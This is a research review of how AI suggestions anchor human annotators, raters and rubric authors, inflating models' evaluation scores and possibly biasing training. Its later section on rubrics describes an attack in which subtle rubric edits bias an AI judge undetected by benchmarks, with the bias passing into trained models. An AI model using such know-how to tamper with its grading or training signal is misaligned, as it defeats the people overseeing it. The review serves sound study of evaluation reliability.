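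In this invented example, a team wants a model to find interview passages in which someone expresses distrust of doctors. People working unaided mark 30 of 100 passages. The model marks 50, of which 20 match. Its precision, the share of its labels that are correct, is 20/50. Its recall, the share of the correct labels that it found, is 20/30. The F1 score combines the two in one number between 0 and 1:

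F1 = 2 × matches / (model's labels + people's labels) = 2 × 20 / (50 + 30) = 0.50

Now suppose the team shows people the model's labels first. They still mark the same 30 passages, but they also accept 15 of the model's 30 extra labels. That makes 45 labels, of which 35 match the model's, so F1 rises to 70/95, or 0.74, even though the model hasn't changed.

Circular grading can also be unfair to other models. Suppose a second model also marks 50 passages, including the same 20 correct ones, but its other 30 are different from the first model's. The two models tie at 0.50 on the unaided labels. On the reviewed labels, the second model scores 40/95, or 0.42, and the team would prefer the first model only because it supplied the suggestions.

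*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) measured this effect with parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Five trained students at MIT worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student corrected another student's analysis, a third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected that of another parser, RBG. The researchers didn't tell the students where the analyses came from. The table shows the percentage of words that each parser got right according to each set of corrected analyses.

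| What people had corrected | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Another student's analysis | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored equally well against labels that people had made without them, but each scored higher against labels based on its own output. Each also scored two or three points higher against labels based on the other's output, presumably because the parsers made some of the same mistakes and the students left them uncorrected.

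### Labelling conversations about vaccines

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested language models on a task with much looser rules. In their preregistered experiment, 410 paid online annotators made more than 7,000 annotations of passages from two sets of community conversations, one in New York in 2022 about Covid resources and vaccine decisions, and one in Boston in 2021 about problems in marginalized communities. Each set had its own codebook, a list of categories with definitions. Community workers wrote the New York codebook, which had 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for people who had influenced a health decision. Five annotators labelled each of 200 passages per city, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

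Some annotators worked unaided. Others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B as a line of text below the passage (in one version marked as coming from AI). Others saw GPT-4's suggestions already highlighted on the form. Most comparisons used the New York passages, and the Boston passages served as a partial replication.

The suggestions did not save time. In New York, annotators took an average of 54 seconds per passage unaided, 66 with highlighted labels and 78 with GPT-4's suggestions as text. The aided groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the extra seconds. They felt more confident about their answers than the unaided group and thought they understood the task and the community better. (The paper contradicts itself on whether confidence also rose in Boston.)

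Annotators' labels matched the model's much more often when they saw its suggestions. The majority applied 40% of GPT-4's labels when working unaided and 81–87% when they saw the suggestions, depending on the format. All five annotators applied 8% of GPT-4's labels unaided and 38% when the form highlighted them.

Majority voting probably makes this change look larger than it was for individuals. If each annotator independently applied a suggested label 45% of the time, a majority of five would apply it about 41% of the time. If suggestions raised each annotator's rate to 70%, the majority would apply it about 84% of the time. Some labels are more obvious than others, so the real individual rates will differ.

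Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 twice, first on the unaided labels and then on those that people had made with its text suggestions. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Label | Unaided labels | Labels made with GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Health Education & Support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, Rapport, & Relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
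| Average of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Llama's average rose by about as much, from 0.44 to 0.79, when it was scored against labels that people had made with its own suggestions. Unaided annotators applied the health education label to only 13 passages, so chance may have exaggerated its increase of 0.56, the largest of the 20, but the averages are much more reliable.

The suggestions would also have changed what a researcher learned about New Yorkers. Unaided annotators found only 4 passages in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data, which made it the rarest of three personal motives. With GPT-4's text suggestions they found 19, and it tied for second place. (The figures for this label don't quite fit together. An appendix counts only 12 uses of it by GPT-4, too few for the reported F1 of 0.81.)

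Schroeder and colleagues note that nobody recommends grading a model on labels it has influenced, but they expect the practice to become more common as more systems ask people to approve a model's output.

### Did people notice labels they had missed?

The suggestions may have improved the labels. Someone who spends less than a minute on a passage and has 20 labels to consider will overlook some. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) points out that even highly trained experts get tired, judge inconsistently and miss details. In the invented example, if all 15 added labels are correct, 0.74 is the right score for the model and 0.50 was too low. The unaided labels in New York were certainly noisy. Annotators reached only low to medium agreement in a preliminary exercise, so even an ideal model would have scored below 1.

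The experiment can't show how much of the rise was improvement. Annotators rated the suggestions between somewhat and very helpful, but anchored annotators might rate them the same way. Annotators also failed the comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without. That is only slightly reassuring, because for the checks the researchers had picked passages that nearly everyone agreed on, and anchoring should matter most where people are unsure.

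Experts could help settle the question by judging the disputed labels without knowing who or what had proposed them. Suppose they judged the 15 labels that reviewers accepted in the invented example. If they upheld 12, the model's F1 would be 0.70, and most of the rise would have been real. If they upheld 3, it would be 0.55, and most of the rise would have come from reviewers following the model. The experts should also see labels that the model never suggested, because asking whether a label applies is a hint that it might.

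Berzak and colleagues ran a test much like this. For each sentence, the one student who hadn't worked on it ranked the competing labels without knowing their source. These judges preferred the labels based on a student's analysis in 57–64% of disagreements, so reviewing a parser's output seems to have let some errors through. The preference rose to 74–85% where a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave. It fell to 52–58% where both parsers had given the same answer, and many of those approvals may have been reasonable. The comparison is slightly unfair to the parser-based labels, since only one person had worked on each of them and two had worked on each of the others.

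Asking people whether they can accept a model's label is less informative than having them label independently, because people can accept a label they would never have chosen. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, annotators first labeled everything independently. Where the model's label differed from theirs, they then read its label and reasoning and said whether the label was acceptable. The paper warns against treating this second round as an independent measure of agreement.

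### Labels without an answer key

Suggestions can also mislead people about questions that have a checkable answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts saw a model's verdict together with its evidence and reasoning. When the verdict was wrong, they did worse than people without help. The researchers could measure this harm because a statement's truth doesn't depend on what raters say. But when a label is a matter of interpretation, the model is scored against the reviewed labels, and there may be no other way to show that its score is too high.

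A suggestion is also harder to reject when more than one answer is defensible. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that several AI models labelled alike, but only 60% on texts the models labelled differently. In the New York codebook, "Health Education & Support" applies if community health educators were a factor in someone's health decisions. Suppose a woman says that a health worker explained the vaccine at her church, and later mentions that she got vaccinated. One careful annotator might apply the label, while another might not because she never says the talk persuaded her. Either could easily accept the opposite answer if a model suggested it.

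This may be one reason why suggestions raised the parsers' scores much less than the language models' scores. The parsers' scores rose by 6 or 7 points out of 100 when people corrected the parser's own output, while the language models' average F1 rose by about a third of the scale. But the scores measure different things, and trained students may be harder to influence than crowdworkers.

Vague categories don't always make people more willing to accept suggestions. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, studied experts who code news reports for the Global Terrorism Database. The experts used the model's suggestion for the country of an attack 92% of the time, but its suggestion for the location only 40%. A location can be anything from a region to a particular site, and the database has conventions for such cases that the model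 hadn't learned. The experts could check vague suggestions against their own standard, which the crowdworkers in New York mostly lacked.

Gu and colleagues also found that suggestions cut coding time by 25%, perhaps because finding a casualty count in several news reports takes longer than reading one passage. Overall, the experts used about two-thirds of the suggestions. They agreed with the model in at least 55% of cases even without seeing its answers, so the suggestions may have changed relatively few of their codes.

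### Experts, newer models and preferences

Schroeder and colleagues called for a follow-up with experts, but nobody appears to have published one that grades the model on both kinds of label. The four policy experts' labels also moved toward the model's, but that was a very small group. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a dataset in which experts reviewed a model's assessments of whether clinical trials were at risk of bias. The paper says that seeing the model's answers probably biased the evaluation of the system, but leaves measuring that bias to future work.

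The closest evidence on experts comes from a test of search engines. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024), professional assessors at NIST, the American standards institute, graded how relevant passages were to a search query, and a tool built on GPT-4o graded the same passages. For each query, the researchers ranked 77 search systems by the assessors' grades and again by the model's, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

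The average was 0.55 when the assessors worked alone. It was 0.62 when the model had removed the passages it rated irrelevant but the assessors couldn't see its grades for the rest, and 0.72 when they could. The difference between 0.62 and 0.72 is the best estimate of the effect of seeing the grades, but it is uncertain because each condition covered only about 30 queries and the assessors had chosen different queries for each.

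Seeing the model's grades barely changed the overall ranking of the search systems. When the researchers averaged each system's scores over all the queries, tau was 0.89 without the model's help and 0.87 with its grades shown. Labels made with a model's help may therefore still be good enough for comparing other systems, even if they make the model that suggested them look better than it is. They are less reliable if one of those systems uses the same model. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) simulated search systems that used an LLM-based assessment tool to order their results, and the tool scored those systems much higher than human assessors did.

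A circular test is invalid even for a good model, because it would also inflate a bad model's score. But the error should shrink as models improve. If a model has an F1 of 0.95 against careful labels made without suggestions, reviewers who accept all its suggestions can raise that score by at most 0.05.

People still follow newer models when the models are wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters, some of whom had help from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the majority of three raters was right 36.7% of the time without help, and 20.6% of the time when the raters had seen up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with a reason for each. Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers. On the questions that Gemini got wrong,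 the majority was right 36.2% of the time without this help and 21.8% with it. The researchers can't show that they assigned raters to these conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of these drops.

The questions included 800 preference comparisons, in which raters chose the better of two chatbot replies. The reply preferred by the person who had the original conversation counted as correct. The majority choice of unaided raters matched it in only 46% of the test pairs, no better than chance, partly because the raters couldn't see the earlier conversation. They therefore had little basis for rejecting a confident explanation.

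Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a user asked whether music can affect hormones badly. The two replies made the same four points, but one ended with a question about whether these resembled what the user had seen in a movie. The user and all three unaided raters preferred that reply. All three raters who saw Sonnet's notes, which described the movie question as out of place, chose the other reply. A developer who graded Sonnet on these raters' votes would have marked its choice as correct.

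## Are people who write rubrics and feedback for AI systems being influenced?

The raters in Shi and colleagues' experiment only chose between two replies. People who write rubrics and feedback also decide what makes a reply good, so an assistant that influenced them could change the standard developers use to grade and train models.

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people who write rubrics or feedback for AI systems to work with or without an AI assistant, then compared what they wrote. The closest study on rubrics, *iRULER*, randomly assigned 36 people to three kinds of AI feedback on the rubrics they were writing, but nobody worked without AI. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared contractors' reviews of AI-written code with and without an AI's help. It measured the reviews' quality, but not whether the AI had changed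 which topics they covered. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) ran a randomized trial and analysed the content, but the feedback was for students.

The answer therefore depends on four conditions: authors use AI tools, the tools favour certain content, the authors keep some of it, and what they keep survives review and changes a model's grades or training. If any condition failed, the influence would not reach the model, so each needs its own evidence.

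### Do these authors use AI tools?

Many online workers seem to use AI when they write answers for researchers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. A hundred of them had collected free-text answers from online workers, often to evaluate models' outputs (58) or to train models (38), and 44 of these 100 had noticed AI-generated answers. The share of workers who use AI could be higher or lower than 44%, because a researcher who noticed one such answer among thousands would be counted, while one who overlooked hundreds would not. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed AI-generated answers, perhaps because they recognise AI text more easily or have run more studies. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts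 of the survey.

Estimates of the share of workers who use AI are older. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on AI to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used it for open-ended questions. About a third is a reasonable guess for those years, but the 2023 workers were summarising texts, a task that is easy to give to a chatbot, and the 2025 figure counts only people who admitted using AI. Ratings and preference comparisons can't easily be checked in the same way because, as Zhang, Pang and colleagues point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025), a multiple-choice answer has no writing style for a detector to examine.

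Most of these workers were probably outsourcing the task to a chatbot without telling anyone. That can ruin a dataset, but it's a different problem from influence on an author, because the worker may have written almost nothing. Help built into the software keeps the author involved. *Xpertbench*, for example, used AI models to draft the rubrics that its experts reworked. According to *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces* (2026), classroom tools commonly work the same way, with the software drafting a rubric and the teacher adapting its criteria, wording and emphasis. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes showing raters critiques written by a model, and warns that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

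Chen and colleagues list 28 published benchmarks that use rubrics and record who wrote the rubrics: experts without AI for 14, people and AI together for 11, and AI alone for three. The 28 are a selection, so the proportions may not hold for benchmarks in general. ProfBench, a test of professional work, forbade its 38 experts to use AI. For other benchmarks, the label "expert" describes how the makers organised the work, which doesn't show whether each contributor had AI writing tools switched on. Even someone who takes a ban seriously may not think of the grey suggested text in an email window as AI assistance.

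### What do AI-written rubrics favour?

Chen and colleagues conclude that AI-written rubrics favour surface features such as format and length, and neglect safety and whether a task is feasible. Their main evidence is *RubricBench*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a collection of 1,147 pairs of AI answers in which people had already chosen the better answer. Annotators wrote a short yes-or-no rubric for each question without seeing the answers. AI models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a model-written rubric, and with the human-written one. The table shows how often four of the seven models agreed with the human choice.

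| Judge | No rubric | AI rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven did 22 to 28 points better with human rubrics than with AI ones. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs. In many, the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. A rubric that rewards length, formatting or confidence will pick the wrong answer more often on these pairs than on ordinary ones, so the gap on ordinary pairs is probably smaller.

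The AI and human rubrics also differed in content. Five methods of generating rubrics reproduced between 26% and 54% of the human-written criteria, and 54–76% of the AI's criteria matched none of the human ones. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations. That seems too harsh, because people mostly wrote four to six criteria per question while three of the methods averaged 13 or more, so many of the extra ones had nothing to match.

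The criteria that AI rubrics omit matter more. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, so it favoured a response that did. The AI rubric checked the arithmetic and favoured a response that assumed 3% and calculated a total. Many users might be happy with that rough figure, but an expert who wanted models to flag missing information would need the omitted criterion. The gap in accuracy between AI and human rubrics was widest on safety questions. With one of the methods, Gemini 3 Flash was right 25% of the time using AI rubrics and 91% using human ones, which specified when a model should refuse.

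*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A user wanted the history and investment strategy of every company listed on NASDAQ. A model writing as a general evaluator produced a rubric that rewarded covering all of them. When a model wrote criteria from five viewpoints, including those of a user, a subject expert and an educator, the combined rubric instead required the answer to acknowledge that covering every company was impractical. The first rubric's omission of this point therefore came partly from the model's instructions, and a tool with better instructions might make less biased suggestions.

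A model's rubrics may also favor its own answers. Chen and colleagues report that the ProfBench team compared rubrics from different sources and found inflated scores when the same model wrote the rubric and did the scoring. They also cite research showing that AI-written rubrics are consistent within a model but differ widely between models. If that's right, the models' biases should partly cancel out in a team whose members use different assistants.

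No person had edited the AI rubrics in these comparisons, and an expert working from suggestions would presumably restore some of what was missing. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested something closer to ordinary AI editing by having a model rewrite experts' criteria, adding qualifiers and examples to make them clearer. Agreement between AI and human graders fell by 15–20%. Including concrete examples without the general rewriting raised agreement by 2–4%. An expert who asks an assistant to make a criterion clearer may therefore get a longer one that AI and human graders agree on less often.

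The models in these studies are also no longer the best available, so the gap between generated and expert rubrics may already have narrowed. *Rubricon*, from October 2026, compares a newer generator's rubrics with experts' by checking whether both rank the same answers similarly.

### Do authors keep what the tools suggest?

Lu and colleagues' trial provides the best evidence on how people write feedback when they can see AI suggestions. Eleven teaching assistants commented on essays by 354 economics students. For each criterion in the course's rubric, the software highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the criterion and drafted a comment. The box for the final comment started empty, so a suggestion reached the student only if the teaching assistant inserted it. The researchers randomly assigned students to get feedback written with or without this help, then swapped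 the two groups for the second essay.

With the AI's suggestions, teaching assistants' feedback on an essay averaged 286 words instead of 157. It contained far more summaries of the student's writing (0.85 per essay instead of 0.15) and somewhat more proposed solutions, but about the same amount of praise. About half of all comments came from the AI's drafts. The designers had instructed the software not to reveal answers, and this preference carried over into the feedback that teaching assistants gave students. Of the comments that raised a problem or proposed a solution, 93% guided students toward finding the answer themselves, compared with 82% without AI.

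The teaching assistants mostly approved. Several said they already knew such guidance was better but rarely had time to write it, and they added hints of their own when a suggestion seemed too vague. When they worked without the AI again, their feedback again fell short on these measures, so the tool doesn't seem to have changed their habits much.

The teaching assistants' verdicts probably changed less than their comments. They left 88.7% of the AI's judgements on individual criteria unchanged, and an expert who independently scored 60 of the essays agreed with the AI on 84.6% of the judgements for those essays. If the teaching assistants would have agreed with the AI about as often on their own, they deferred to it only occasionally. But they might have agreed with it less often, since their scores varied a good deal from person to person when they had no AI.

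McAleese and colleagues studied people whose work is much closer to training an AI. OpenAI drew its contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT, and they had a median of five years' experience with Python. They reviewed code written by ChatGPT, and in some cases the form already contained a review by CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to find bugs. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments or kept them word for word, but less often reworded them or added new ones.

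The assisted reviews covered serious problems more completely than the unassisted ones, but they also contained more trivial complaints and more bugs that didn't exist. CriticGPT's own reviews contained even more of these, so the contractors had removed some of the AI's false problems and left others in. This is fairly direct evidence that people who write feedback on AI answers keep some of an AI's mistakes, at least when the form already contains the AI's review.

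These two studies apply well to written feedback, where the author comments on an existing answer. They apply less well to rubrics, where the author also decides what to look for. The four policy experts' topic lists are relevant to rubrics because the pair who started from a model's list ended up with far fewer topics than the pair who worked alone.

In the *iRULER* experiment, participants designed rubrics for judging advertisements and student speeches. All of them got AI feedback, but those with the full system could also click on a score to see the reasons for it, or replace their rubric with the AI's improved version. Their final rubrics averaged 86 out of 100, compared with 78 and 80 in the two groups with simpler feedback. However, an AI gave these scores, using the same standards it had based its advice on. The result shows that participants moved toward the AI's standards for a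 good rubric, which may differ from an expert's. The researchers checked the AI's scoring of essays against human experts, but not its scoring of rubrics. One participant said of an overlap between two criteria, "I only thought about it when they mentioned it."

Rubric authors also change their criteria once they see them in use. *iRULER* cites research in which evaluators added, split and revised criteria as they read more outputs. In its own final study, a participant noticed that the AI was correcting grammar under a criterion meant for organisation, and decided to narrow the criterion to structure alone. This made the rubric clearer, but it also shows how an author can adapt a standard to the way one model applies it.

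Experiments on ratings and labels are less similar to writing rubrics and feedback, because the rater writes nothing, but they help show when people follow an AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters checked claims that a model was unsure about. Seeing only the evidence the model had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when its verdict was right and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong. With more practice, the raters stopped benefiting from the evidence, and those who also saw the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than those without help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people instead saw the model's two most likely answers. Their accuracy rose by 17 points when the model was right and didn't fall when it was wrong, perhaps because the second answer was sometimes correct.

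An author's attitude to AI may also matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected tables that an AI had filled in, and those who liked AI less corrected more of its errors. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a team of AI enthusiasts, which an AI company may well recruit, could be more easily influenced than average.

### From a suggestion to a different winner

Suppose the cardiologist's rubric for the man with chest pain and a numb left arm is used to rank two answers, both written in plain language. Answer A says he may be having a heart attack and should call an ambulance now. Answer B says, under neat headings, that the cause could be a heart attack, a strained muscle or acid reflux, and that he should see his doctor this week.

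The cardiologist intended to write three criteria. She meant to require an ambulance in one of them, but while typing she accepted the suggestion "consult a healthcare professional" instead. The assistant then suggested a criterion about other possible causes, and she kept it because good doctors consider them.

| Criterion: the answer … | Intended points | Final points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
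| tells him to call an ambulance now | 5 | – | pass | fail |
| tells him to consult a healthcare professional | – | 5 | pass | pass |
| says that it may be a heart attack | 3 | 3 | pass | pass |
| uses plain language | 1 | 1 | pass | pass |
| explains other possible causes | – | 3 | fail | pass |

Under the rubric she intended, A scores 9 out of 9 points and B scores 4. Under the rubric she submitted, A scores 9 out of 12 and B scores 12. The weaker wording alone would have produced a tie, but the extra criterion puts B, the dangerous answer, ahead.

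In training, the reversal matters more than the size of the gap. Fu and colleagues used GRPO, a training method that compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same question:

advantage = (S − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here S is the answer's score, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The method makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If A and B are the only answers in the group, the higher-scoring one has an advantage of about +1 and the other about −1, however close their scores are. The submitted rubric would therefore push the model toward B as strongly as the intended one would have pushed it toward A. Real groups contain more answers and training uses many questions, so one bad rubric among thousands should do little harm, but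 a bias that recurs in many rubrics is more worrying.

Reviewers might catch the problem. A second cardiologist would probably object at once if they saw the rubric's scores for both answers, but if they read only the rubric, they might assume that "healthcare professional" includes an ambulance crew. Some review procedures could even favour criteria suggested by an AI assistant. For *RubricBench*, two annotators worked separately and a senior reviewer then kept only the criteria that had consensus. This is a sensible way to remove one person's quirks, but if both annotators had used the same assistant, its suggestions would have been among the criteria most likely to be kept.

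Different rubrics produce different models. Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 2,000 questions and changed only how the rubrics were written. With rubrics written from five viewpoints, the model scored 1.7 points higher on BiGGen Bench, a general test, and 3.4 points higher on HealthBench-Hard than with the best single-viewpoint rubrics. But AI wrote all of these rubrics, and they differed by more than a few phrases, so the result doesn't show that a model would change if an expert accepted an occasional AI suggestion.

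Small edits to a rubric can bias an AI judge if someone chooses them to do so. Chen and colleagues describe an attack that makes subtle, natural-looking changes to rubrics while keeping the original criteria. The most effective changes reduced a judge's accuracy on the targeted subject by up to 27.9%, while its results on standard benchmarks held steady. Models trained on the judge's preferences then acquired the bias, and replacing the rubric afterwards didn't remove it. Ordinary writing suggestions should do much less damage, because an assistant would hit on the most harmful wording only by chance, while an attacker searches for it. But the attack shows that bias in a rubric can reach a trained model without affecting the usual tests.

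### What do authors miss without help?

The assistant could also have improved the cardiologist's rubric, for example by suggesting that a good answer tells the man not to drive himself to hospital. A fair comparison has to include what authors miss when they work without AI. In OpenAI's research, contractors made fewer comments without help, even though they typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. Some didn't know the Python libraries in question. In Lu and colleagues' trial, several teaching assistants who had worked without AI realised while marking the final essays that they had missed mistakes in the first drafts.

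McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases lowered the rating substantially. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison probably exaggerates how many flaws CriticGPT helped people find. It had selected the answers most likely to have problems, and a convincing critique may have led some reviewers to mark down a good answer. Still, CriticGPT very likely found real flaws that ChatGPT would otherwise have learned to repeat.

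In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked legal requirements for default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Some followed wrong AI advice on points that unaided reviewers got right, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the gains from correct advice outweighed the losses.

It's unclear how much AI suggestions improve feedback. Students who received AI-assisted comments scored about 5 points out of 100 higher on their revisions (d = 0.5), but the system that suggested the comments also scored the revisions. The two groups did about equally well on a later test, marked by people who didn't know which feedback each student had received. Lu and colleagues suggest that one revision gives students too little practice to affect a test. It's also possible that the revisions improved mainly in ways the AI had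 suggested.

AI help is easiest to defend when someone can check the result, as when a contractor runs code to see whether a bug exists. No such test can settle whether an answer should mention other causes of chest pain, or how many points that deserves. Developers hire cardiologists to make those judgements. McAleese and colleagues warn that AI critics may remove some human biases while introducing new, consistent ones, which could make training worse.

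### How strong is each link?

There is strong evidence that crowdworkers use AI tools, and so do experts on projects that openly build AI into their process, but we don't know how much other experts use them. There is good evidence that rubrics written entirely by AI are slanted, at least with the models of early 2026. The evidence is weaker for short suggestions, which nobody seems to have compared with what rubric authors would have written alone.

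AI tools are probably influencing some of the people who write rubrics and feedback, but nobody has measured by how much. There is good evidence that authors keep some of what the tools suggest when they write feedback, and they likely do the same with rubrics. The evidence is weakest on whether those suggestions go on to affect models. Changing a rubric can change a model, but no study has followed a suggestion from an expert's screen through review and into a model's behaviour, so whether this has noticeably changed any released model is an open question.

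## What reduces the influence, and how can a team test for it?

A team that hires experts to write rubrics can try to limit the influence of AI suggestions before it knows whether that influence has changed any released model. It could warn the experts, label the AI's text, ask them to think before they see it, or change the assistant. Researchers have tested all of these remedies, mostly on students and online workers, and the easiest ones have reduced the influence least.

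### Warnings and labels

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that, in its second experiment, neither warning people about the autocomplete's bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift in their opinions. The experiment could have missed a small benefit because it divided participants among several groups. The result surprised the researchers because, as Sterling Williams-Ceci told PsyPost, similar warnings had helped people resist misinformation. They now wonder whether a warning has to appear alongside each biased suggestion.

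Warning people just before they decided whether to use an AI draft didn't help. In a follow-up experiment in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, 669 people wrote a paragraph and then edited an AI's version. Most of them had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing and again before choosing between the two paragraphs. Some pop-ups said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, an effect writers had said they disliked. No version of the pop-up reliably changed how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own.

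Warnings have done better in a simple labelling task. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify images of 2,500 cells as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on which of two colours was more common. A fictitious AI recommended an answer for each of the first 60 images. It was right about 50 of them and always wrong about the other ten, which all had the same 40/60 split of colours. The researchers then switched it off for another 25 images. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of image that the AI always got wrong. (The figures for the second experiment average two versions of the task.)

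| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
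| 3 | Same warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, stating the error rate seemed to work better than stating the equivalent success rate, but the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment. In the third, which repeated the second with an extra group, it made hardly any difference while the AI was on.

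Warnings probably help somewhat with this task, but not dependably. The warned groups made fewer errors in every comparison. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in the third experiment still protected people once the AI was off, because the unwarned group then made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, while the warned group didn't. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, which weakens that conclusion.

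One possible reason warnings work better here than in essay writing is that participants who were told the AI makes mistakes could check it by looking at the colours again. A writer warned that an assistant is biased may find nothing false in a suggested sentence about the death penalty and accept it anyway.

A warning takes only seconds to read, but it can make people resist good advice. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, while ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists. People who first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party changed their beliefs 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and argued back more. If the economists are right, the warning left people further from the truth. An expert who has learned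 to distrust an assistant might likewise reject a criterion that her rubric needs.

Labelling the AI's text seems to do even less than warning people about it. In the New York experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, one group of annotators saw "Suggested tags:" above the model's labels, and another saw "Suggested tags from AI:". In both groups, the majority applied more than 80% of GPT-4's suggestions, and annotators rated them about equally helpful. Mentioning AI also added less than a second to the time spent per passage. Annotators who weren't told may have guessed that the suggestions came from a machine, in which case the AI label added no information. A label could even increase the AI's influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people deferred more to an answer when they believed it came from an AI.

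### Judging or writing first

People who can already do a task well before they use an AI might notice its mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested this idea in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), using the same cell images and an AI that was again always wrong about one kind of image.

In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, the AI misled people. Those who used it misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten images it got wrong, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The second experiment, with 199 online participants, tested whether the effect lasted after the AI was turned off. With the AI on, the aided group misclassified 35% of these images, compared with 6% for the unaided group. With it off, the aided group still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for the unaided group.

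The aided group also carried the AI's bias over to images they had never seen it judge. Five of the later images had equal numbers of each colour, so neither answer was right. People who had worked with the AI classified an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for people who hadn't.

In the third experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI, in different orders. Those who started alone misclassified only 7% of the critical images, but 37% once they had the AI's recommendations. Doing the task well unaided first gave them no visible protection. Those who started with the AI misclassified 37%, and still got 33% wrong after it was removed, even though they were told it was off. About 81% of all participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

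The AI-free phase came straight after the AI-assisted one, so these experiments can't show whether the bias would last until the next day. The researchers offer two explanations for why the bias persisted. People may need time to start looking carefully again after relying on recommendations, or they may have learned the AI's mistake as if it were the rule. The second would be worse for a team of experts, because a break from the assistant wouldn't necessarily undo it.

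Practising alone is also different from answering the case at hand before seeing the AI's suggestion. The participants who started alone had classified different images from those on which the AI later misled them. A cardiologist who lists her essential criteria for a question before the assistant suggests any can compare its suggestions with her own list. Doctors diagnosing skin conditions deferred to the AI less when they answered first, but the dermatologists who answered before seeing CORA's advice still gave up some of their correct answers.

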